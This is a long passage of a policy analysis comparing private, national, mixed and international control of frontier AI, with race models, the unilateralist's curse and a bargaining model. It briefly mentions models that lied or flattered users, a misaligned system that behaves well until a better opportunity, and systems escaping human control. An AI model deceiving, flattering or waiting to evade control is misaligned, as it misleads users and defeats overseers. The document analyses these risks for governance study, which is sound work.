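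Having more companies weakens the corporate veto, because a government refused by one company can turn to another. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could still negotiate with OpenAI. If there were ten companies, each with a 20% chance of agreeing to something terrible, a government would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one willing partner. So the corporate veto works best with a single company, while the benefits of competition that Hadshar and Davidson describe require several. A law could forbid every company from agreeing, but that doesn't help when the government is the one asking.

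### How widely shares spread influence

Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude the roughly 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American, though people often assume that a public project would be more representative than a private one. He compares public and private projects using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

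The Gini coefficient is *G* = 1 − 2*B*, where *B* is the area under the Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of people's shares of influence, from the least influential person to the most. For an American project, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line to 1. The area under it is a triangle with a base of 0.042 and a height of 1, so *B* is 0.021 and *G* is 0.958, or about 0.96. This assumes that all Americans would have equal influence, which Bostrom considers optimistic.

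Bostrom estimates that the Gini coefficient for global share ownership is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, though nobody has measured it precisely. He starts from the coefficient for wealth, about 0.89, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the US, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth but 54% of public equities.

If a fraction *f* of the world shared all the influence equally and everyone else had none, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − *f*. Bostrom's figures of 0.96 and 0.91 are therefore equivalent to expanding the group with influence from 4% of humanity to between 8% and 10%. That is a modest improvement for a model promoted for its openness. His estimate is also for shares in general, and ownership of a few AI companies whose founders keep large stakes could be more unequal.

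A small shareholder has very little say. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.3 trillion, $10,000 buys about one part in 130 million of the company. If every share carried one vote, that stake would have roughly the weight of one ballot in the 2024 American presidential election, in which more than 150 million people voted. But someone with $1 billion of shares would have 100,000 times as many votes as the small shareholder.

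Companies can also give some shares more votes than others. Bostrom's example has three classes, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and he would restrict the stronger classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 90% of the shares were in the weakest class, 9% in the middle and 1% in the strongest, the owners of that 1% would cast about 85% of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that he would like both votes and profits to be widely distributed. But such shares could spread profits around the world while leaving control with the founders. He acknowledges that a few people already hold controlling stakes in Meta and in Google's parent company, Alphabet.

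Many small investors never vote on company decisions. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which manage other people's investments, together control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. Bostrom compares this to citizens delegating power to elected representatives. The comparison seems generous, because people who choose a fund for its fees or returns aren't choosing a policy on AI safety.

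People who own no shares would need others to act for them. Governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares on their behalf, and any government can regulate AI products sold within its borders. Taxes would give non-owners some of the profits but no control over the companies. Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, and asks which realistic alternative would give them more. That question is a good reply to supporters of an American national project. A project run jointly by many governments might be fairer, but he thinks it would be slow to set up and hard to protect from spies.

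### The free-market case

Adam Thierer makes a case for private ownership that depends much less on fears about AI. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he opposes even partial state ownership, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of the large AI companies. He argues that people find out which ideas work by trying them in the market and sometimes failing. Some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. He expects that if officials decided which firms and methods deserved support, companies would spend their effort pleasing politicians instead of improving their products.

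One of Thierer's examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to reform it in the late 1970s, but Kahn decided the board was so attached to protecting the airlines that the only remedy was to abolish it. Thierer also reports that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He fears that a government with similar stakes in AI companies would use them to influence the models' output. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has already threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war.

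The steel plant supports Thierer's claim that governments interfere in companies they partly own. But the airline and broadcasting examples show that regulators can also protect or bully companies the government doesn't own, which is as much a problem for Hadshar and Davidson's regulated companies as for nationalized ones. The airline case also suggests that governments can regulate safety without controlling prices, because federal safety rules for aircraft stayed in force after the board that had controlled fares was abolished.

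Thierer does want some law, but he prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to government ownership. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he urged Congress to adopt a single national framework for AI and warned about many separate state rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks Congress in *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* to reject federal stakes and clarify the limits of agencies' existing powers.

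These writers and Hadshar and Davidson all oppose nationalization, but they would disagree about the law that should replace it. Thierer objects that nationalization would bring extensive reviews and licensing, but the body that Hadshar and Davidson suggest to approve large training runs would need both. His argument about speech is directly relevant to the danger of tyranny, because a government that controls what people read is harder to remove. His argument about innovation is less reassuring, because faster progress makes safety work more likely to fall behind AI capabilities.

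### Competing to be trusted

The main objection to having several companies is still that close rivalry puts pressure on safety work. This pressure matters most at a critical level of capability, when, as Bostrom explains, a developer may need to pause to build and test new safeguards. A leader with a less careful competitor just behind may skip that pause even if everyone in the company thinks pausing is wise.

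Defenders of competition answer that companies also compete to be trusted. Forethought expects companies to examine competitors' systems for faults, and to publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

Customers can notice a system that lies to them or deletes their files, but they may miss a misaligned one that behaves well in everyday use and waits for a better opportunity. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project* pointed to several companies whose models told blatant lies in early 2025. Many customers, including the commenter, switched to those models anyway because they were more capable. OpenAI did withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, so complaints can change what companies do, at least when the fault is obvious.

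The same commenter had seen companies pressed to publish safety policies, but thought most of the resulting policies were weak and noted that some developers had published none. One author replied that customers needn't judge the evidence themselves. A few experts could check whether a system was safe, and everyone else could rely on a regulator or a government safety institute, as they do with other complicated products. Competition for trust would then depend on law as well as markets, because the experts would need access to systems that a company might prefer to keep private.

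By the end of the exchange, that author had become more worried about racing but doubted that an ordinary government-led project would do much better. The author still thought that two projects were probably better than one, but that two were probably better than six. The United States already has five leading developers.

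## Mixed ownership, international projects and the refusal of both

A government can leave AI companies privately owned and still make many of their decisions. Several governments could run a project together, or agree that nobody should build superintelligence at all. Each proposal changes who decides, but all of them still need a state that can enforce rules.

### Control without ownership

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described soft nationalization in detail in 2024. They expect the US government to acquire much of an owner's power over frontier AI without buying the companies. They think a full takeover is unlikely because private investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry, AI is closely integrated with Google's and Meta's other businesses, and officials would fear losing the American lead. They expect Washington to add powers one at a time as its national security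 concerns grow, though they don't advocate any of these changes.

Cheng and Katzke call these powers policy levers and sort them into thirteen groups. The main ones, roughly from the least intrusive to the most, are:

1. Companies report large training runs, dangerous capabilities and security incidents.
2. Officials inspect the companies or work inside them permanently, as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at power plants.
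3. Researchers need security clearances, and companies must guard model weights to a government standard.
4. The government decides which customers, countries and uses a model may serve.
5. A company needs approval for each large training run, much as a drug company does for a new medicine.
6. The government caps or allocates computing power.
7. It appoints directors or executives, as it did at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.
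8. It takes a minority stake, a "golden share" with a veto over major decisions, or a majority, as at General Motors in 2009.
9. It buys a company outright, as it did with the bankrupt railways that became Conrail in 1976, or merges the labs into a federal agency.

The lighter options are ordinary regulation, and the last is traditional nationalization. The US government has not tried them in order. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In the same month his commerce secretary barred all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models.

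Licences for training runs would let officials stop a dangerous project without running it themselves, but the same powers could also be used to speed up a training run. Cheng and Katzke expect national security to determine how the government uses its powers, and they doubt that the government would slow frontier AI unless an international agreement also bound rivals such as China. In one of their scenarios, American intelligence learns in 2029 that China is close to fielding swarms of autonomous drones, and Washington responds by requiring the labs to put substantial resources into military AI.

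### Public shares in private companies

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A month later Sam Altman was floating the idea that every leading AI company should give 5% of its shares to an American sovereign fund, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. When TIME later asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might." CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the likely model, the government's purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a board seat.

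By about the start of December, the government held or had agreed stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump had raised the idea of adding Nvidia. Congress approved none of this. Anthropic instead committed 5% of its shares in October to its own public benefit fund, subject to a shareholder vote, with more to follow if the company's value rises, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund would share some of the profits without giving the government control over the company.

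Kalash grants that companies might welcome a small public stake, since it could cost them less than strict regulation or a break-up. He warns that a state can't credibly be a company's shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If officials blocked a new model and the company lost a fifth of its value, the public fund would lose $14 billion on paper. The government already has some reason to regulate profitable companies lightly, because it taxes them. A stake in only one company would add a reason to favour it over its rivals. Altman's version, with a stake in every leading company, removes that favouritism but gives the state a larger interest in opposing any industry-wide slowdown.

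Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. He would cap or suspend the fund's votes and leave safety rules to independent regulators and courts. The stake would then probably do little harm, but it would do nothing for safety, since a shareholder without votes can't stop a training run. The Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* reports that Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, sees the government's growing stakes in the AI supply chain as useful leverage for a future president who wants to regulate the industry. A president could use that leverage to demand political favours or more safety testing. If the government wants to be able to stop a company, a golden share limited to safety decisions would be more useful than a claim to 5% of the profits.

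### A laboratory that many states run

CERN, the European physics laboratory that built the Large Hadron Collider, is a common model for an AI project run by several states. Governments pay for it, scientists from many countries work there, and each member state has one vote on its council. An AI laboratory with the same rule would give Slovakia as many votes as the United States, which the US government seems unlikely to accept.

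CERN also has few secrets to keep, because its founding convention excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. Bostrom points out that an AI laboratory would have to protect code and models while employing people from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. He also doubts that it could match a company's speed, or that governments would pay for a project large enough to take a commanding lead. Companies and national projects would carry on alongside a joint laboratory unless every capable country also agreed to ban them.

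### A consortium with weighted votes

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, prefers the example of Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. He and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and a small group of allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Votes were allocated by each country's expected use of the system, so the US began with 60.1%, and its share could not fall below 50.5% as others joined.

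For important decisions, however, the US needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so it also needed some European votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously. The US had won these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its votes at 40%.

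MacAskill adapts this design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. The US would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the development work.

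The US could settle most questions alone with its simple majority. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The founders' agreement matters because the US might reach two-thirds of the votes alone. Shares bought by companies would carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23%, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. That would be enough if the rule counts only shares that carry votes. The draft treaty that MacAskill attaches, which Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* prints in full, requires only two-thirds of the votes, so the allies might have no veto.

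To stop rivals, members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved it. Countries outside the project that observed the same limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI trade. China could join, but not as a founder, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. But China already faces American chip controls and has models close to the best American ones, so losing the rest of its AI trade might not persuade it to accept the limit.

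MacAskill would encrypt the weights and divide the key with a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. The project would hide the key in the equation of a curve that any six points determine, and give each of the nine founders one point. Any six founders could work out the curve and recover the key, while five would learn nothing about it. This protects stored copies, but the weights must be decrypted to run the model, and half of the data centres would be on American soil.

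The founders would therefore also hold kill switches for the data centres, in case the US seized the centres once it had AGI. MacAskill admits that the US might refuse this. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

### MacAskill's case and Bostrom's objections

A single government could turn into a dictatorship once it had AGI, and competing companies might not be able to pause. MacAskill thinks a coalition would lower both risks. Its members would have a monopoly, at least briefly, so they could slow down for a few months at the most dangerous point. Each member would also fear being pushed aside by the others, so it would demand checks on them.

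MacAskill and Hadshar add an argument about political power in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If AI systems improve themselves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might be able to disarm every other power, which would make it a de facto world government. Company boards weren't designed to control that much power, and a chief executive could outwit or ignore the directors. Several democracies running the project together would at least have some practice at restraining one another. MacAskill and Hadshar would also give the arrangement an end date, as Intelsat's founders did, because they doubt that anyone can design a good world government in advance.

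Bostrom answers that a treaty would take a long time and a lot of public money. Intelsat's founders needed about two years to agree on their first terms, and its satellites first covered every continent in 1969. That was quick for an international organisation, but if Aschenbrenner is right about the pace of AI, an AI project that moved at the same speed might be too slow. Intelsat also didn't have a complete monopoly, because the Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, and several countries built their own satellite networks.

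Bostrom also asks why governments that had become willing to close their own projects would need a new treaty organisation. They might instead accept a private company if they could buy shares in it, as in his open global investment model. He concedes that China could find a joint project easier to accept than an American corporation. A joint project would also prevent most of the tax revenue from going to Washington.

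The security problem remains even in a small coalition. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the idea unworkable. MacAskill expects that more government involvement would make security better than at private companies, but accepts that including more countries could make it worse than in a purely American project.

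MacAskill would also have the project fund training runs three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, so that nobody else could keep up. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks more control over its last stages would be worth it. Someone who doubts that the project would stop when it needed to should disagree. In a footnote, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the idea. He now thinks it more likely that self-improvement through software alone will be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. Both would strengthen the case for leaving development to companies under law.

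### The call to build nothing yet

All of these plans assume that somebody can control the finished system. People who want to prohibit superintelligence deny this, and if they are right, it hardly matters who builds the system. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, argues that a superintelligent system could pursue aims of its own, whereas a nuclear bomb does nothing until a person decides to use it. Nobody yet knows how to keep a system far more capable than people under human control, and AI capabilities are improving much faster than research into that problem.

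Andrea Miotti, founder of the non-profit ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down, as the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI propose, would not reduce this danger. That seems too strong, because a slower pace would leave more time for alignment research. His claim would hold if the research had no prospect of success, or if the companies spent the extra months on something else.

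The demand has unusually broad support. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the signatories of an October 2025 statement include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. They asked for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and until the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal a requirement for adequate safety measures and not a ban in the usual sense. American teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and campaign organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the demand.

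Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed bans on superintelligence in September 2026. On 8 September the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that would ban it in the UK and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American bill, which some researchers and engineers at leading AI companies endorsed, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The American bill would go further than the 2025 statement by banning superintelligence permanently and pausing other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

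Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump had told the United Nations the day before, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Democratic gains in November gave the bill a better chance in Congress, but not enough votes to override his veto.

Every version of the ban relies on states. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found, according to the sponsors' statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Such an agency would know more about frontier AI, and have more power over it, than any government body does now. A ban therefore still raises the worry about concentrated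 power, though an inspector that is not allowed to build the technology is less frightening than a government that owns it.

Enforcement would also have to begin before superintelligence exists. The bill covers systems that surpass people in most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Officials can't safely wait to test a finished system, so they would have to forbid the steps that lead to one. Casar says the bill targets AI that builds more advanced versions of itself without human input. But the leading companies already use AI heavily in their research, and someone would have to decide how much human input is enough.

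The sponsors would rely on agreements and export controls abroad. Miotti wants the US and its allies to prevent and deter superintelligence anywhere in the world. That might mean sanctions against a small country, but it could also mean threatening China, a nuclear power.

MacAskill's consortium would need much the same ban on outside training, and so would a joint laboratory that wanted a monopoly. One advantage of a complete prohibition over both is that no government has to fear that the countries enforcing the rule will get superintelligence first. Its weakness is that members gain only safety by obeying, which a government that doesn't believe in the danger won't value.

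### Stopping, checking and leaving

The arrangements differ most when a powerful party wants to leave. A small country that left an international project would lose the project's benefits and have little effect on it, but if the US left, it could take half of the data centres and most of the money with it.

| Arrangement | Who can say stop | Who can check | What happens if one party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
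| One American government project | The president, or Congress by law or by cutting funds | Congress, courts and officials with security clearances | Staff can resign, but there is no second Western project for them to join |
| Several companies under law | Each company for its own models, and the government for all of them | Regulators, outside researchers and, to some extent, competitors | The other companies carry on, and one that moves abroad may escape the rules |
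| Soft nationalization | Companies, and officials who hold licensing powers or a golden share | Inspectors inside the companies | A company that refuses to cooperate invites heavier levers, including a takeover |
| Public stake without votes | The company and its regulators, but not the fund | Regulators; the fund sees only what shareholders see | The fund sells its shares, and control of the models doesn't change |
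| Joint laboratory like CERN | The council of member states | Staff and delegates from every member | The laboratory loses money, and departing researchers take their knowledge home |
| MacAskill's consortium | The US on most questions, and founders through the kill switches | All the founders, if they have real access to the data centres | A small member loses its benefits; if the US leaves, the others can try to shut down the data centres |
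| International prohibition | Each government on its own territory | Inspectors whom the parties agree to admit | The others can impose sanctions or make threats, but may start building too |

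## Whether the number of holders or their kind drives the risk

A merger, a treaty or a ban changes how many parties decide about frontier AI, and usually what kind of party decides as well. In a formal model, however, a researcher can change only the number of rivals. Researchers choose most of the values in such models themselves, so nobody can use the models to learn how likely a catastrophe is. They are more useful for finding out what an argument about the number of rivals depends on.

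### Trading safety for speed

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to cut safety work because the first to succeed gains most. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's system affects the outcome. It works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so if the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

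A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more skilful one by cutting precautions, but when *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting them gains little.

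In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so its expected payoff rises by *εse*/*µ*. But its own system also becomes riskier, and since it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, this lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

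In this formula, the number of rivals and their enmity affect the risk only through their product. Two rivals with an enmity of 1 are therefore as dangerous as five with an enmity of 0.4, or ten with 0.2. Replacing ten companies with two governments would reduce the risk only if the governments were less than five times as hostile to each other as the companies had been.

Governments might well be more hostile to their rivals than companies are. The owners of a company that loses the race still live in a world with working AI, and may even hold shares in the winner. A government may think a rival's success threatens its survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind. Bostrom's proposal to let rival countries buy shares in American AI companies would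 lower this enmity, because a shareholder profits when the company wins.

Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams, but OpenAI probably minds losing to Anthropic less than Washington minds losing to Beijing. There is now a fairly mild race among several companies alongside a bitter one between two countries.

What the teams know also changes the risk. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give when *µ* = 2:

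| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races instead. The leader has to cut its safety until the second team no longer gains by cutting its own, which happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so runs a 70% risk of disaster.

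In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but beyond that point more information can lower it. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams can also lower the risk, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is seldom weak. If capabilities are all unknown or all public, adding teams increases any risk there is.

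Frontier companies publish test results for the models they release but often keep their best internal models private, so they fall between the last two rows of the table. Two bitter enemies are safer than five half-hostile competitors in both rows, by 11 percentage points in one and 3 in the other. A modest change in the estimates of how hostile the holders are would reverse that order.

### Later race models

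*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every team equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk falls only on the player who ignored safety. That assumption fits a faulty product that ruins the company selling it reasonably well, but it fits a system that escapes human control poorly. When the harm is shared, each holder weighs only the harm to itself.

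*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of companies affects the risk of catastrophe in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that could destroy every company, and each company considers only its own potential losses. Gan borrows a scenario in which three companies race through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The model puts that chance at 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five.

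These figures illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts, since the model assumes the 75%. If the three companies all obeyed one limit on research, set to maximize their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. That is a reduction of 69 percentage points, compared with 22 from cutting the number of companies from three to two. The effect of the common limit is this large partly because Gan assumes that safety research keeps making progress during the extra months.

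Gan also considers what happens if each new company adds its own danger instead of taking a share of a fixed total. Companies then don't necessarily race harder as their number grows beyond three. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies, because the number of dangerous projects grows.

In Gan's model, one company's small act of restraint makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than *n*(*n* − 2) times what each company would have without it, where *n* is the number of companies. Otherwise, the rivals speed up to take advantage. With two companies this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three companies the prize must be worth more than three times what each would have without it, and with five, more than fifteen times.

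Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful that one company's example could influence others. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the university department where two of them work, they find that competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to doing so. But they also find that more companies make the race riskier, because each spends more of its limited resources on speed and less on safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A government that is sure its rival will build superintelligence could reason the same way.

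In the result most relevant to choosing between states and companies, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious government-backed developer can lower the risk even though it adds another competitor, partly because it encourages private developers to be more careful. In this case, the kind of holder matters more than the number. But the government-backed developer would have to put safety ahead of speed, and Aschenbrenner's wartime project would put speed first.

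Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company may delay releasing a product to learn from a rival's experience first. They find that a race to the bottom is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar. The leading AI companies use much the same methods, so competition probably pushes them toward a race to the bottom more than it delays their releases.

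*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies the idea that states are safest when they know little about each other's capabilities. States that learn more may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete harder. An American intelligence report on China's AI could have either effect, because the two countries' best models perform almost equally well but China has far fewer advanced chips.

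### One mistaken holder is enough

Even holders who mean well and aren't racing each other can cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers agents who all want what is best for the world but disagree about whether some action is wise. If any of them can take the action alone, the one most optimistic about it decides for everyone, which the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

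Each of *n* agents estimates the value of the action, with an independent random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, each agent has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The same formula gave about 10% for two holders and 40% for ten in the earlier example of recklessness, where *p* was 5%, but here all the agents are careful and well-meaning. *p* can easily be higher than 5%. If the harm equals one standard deviation of the agents' errors, *p* is about 16%, and the chance that at least one agent acts is 29% with two agents, 50% with four and 82% with ten.

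The advantage of having fewer holders shrinks quickly if governments have worse judgment than companies. The United States has only five leading developers. If each has a 5% chance of error, two governments with a 12% chance each would be about as dangerous as the five companies together.

It is hard to tell from the cases that Bostrom and colleagues describe whether governments judge better or worse than private parties. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret, for selfish reasons as well as prudent ones. The staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

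The physicist Joseph Rotblat's story suggests that rivalry between states can distort anyone's judgement. In 1939 he realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues about the idea, which set off the British bomb project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. A government that suspects a rival of building superintelligence may make the same kind of error, which would make *p* high when it matters most.

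The formula also assumes that each holder errs independently. If all of them always made the same judgement, ten would be no more dangerous than two. For an intermediate case, let the holders share one judgement half of the time and judge independently otherwise. With *p* at 5%, the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

| How often all holders share one judgement | Two holders | Ten holders |
|---|---|---|
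| Never | 10% | 40% |
| Half of the time | 7% | 23% |
| Always | 5% | 5% |

AI companies hire from one another, read the same papers and use many of the same safety tests. If a shared test misses some form of misalignment, all of the companies could miss it. Merging them would therefore remove less risk than the simple formula implies. Two governments working in secret might be less likely than two companies to make the same mistakes.

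Shared errors also weaken Davidson's hope that one careful developer might rescue the rest. If five projects each have a 40% chance of building a safe system, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92% if their outcomes are independent, but only 40% if they all succeed or fail together.

By the same arithmetic, an agreement that needs everyone's consent is more likely to fail as the number of parties grows. If each party independently has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sensible pause, the chance that at least one rejects it is 19% with two parties and 65% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a resolution. Having fewer holders therefore makes it easier both to prevent a harmful act and to agree on a useful one.

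A binding vote helps much more. Suppose five companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous training run. If each acts alone, there is a 23% chance that at least one goes ahead. If they obey a majority vote, the chance falls to about 0.1%, as long as their errors are independent. Two governments acting alone would still have a 10% chance, so by this measure five companies bound by a vote are far safer. A government can force its own companies to obey such a vote, but Bostrom and colleagues note that national laws create a new unilateralist situation between nations, in which the country that most favors the project is the most likely to permit it.

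*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues give an example of one way to do this, in which an agent should act only if its estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when two agents could act, and at least 1 when four could. Each holder should therefore become more cautious as others join, but competition gives companies a reason to become less cautious.

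Another reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, appeals to history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from mavericks most people opposed, and that Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to his colleagues. An employee who exposes a hidden fault in an AI system also acts unilaterally, and more people would know enough to do that at several companies than in a single secret state project.

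### Keeping to a bargain

Suppose *n* equal rivals have agreed on restraint and share a prize equally in every period, such as the profits from AI systems they all consider safe. The prize is worth 1, so each gets 1/*n*. A rival that cheats takes the whole prize for *k* periods, until the others catch it, and gets nothing afterwards. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight each rival puts on the next period relative to the current one. At *δ* = 0.9, a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today.

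The value of staying honest for ever is

(1/*n*)(1 + *δ* + *δ*² + …) = (1/*n*) / (1 − *δ*).

The value of cheating is

1 + *δ* + … + *δ*ᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − *δ*ᵏ) / (1 − *δ*).

Honesty pays if the former is at least as large as the latter. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*ᵏ, so restraint holds if

*δ*ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

A larger group needs more patience because each member's honest share is smaller, while a cheat still takes everything. Slower detection also requires more patience, because the cheat keeps the prize for longer. The lowest *δ* at which restraint holds is:

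| | Caught after one period | After two periods | After four periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rivals | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Six rivals | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

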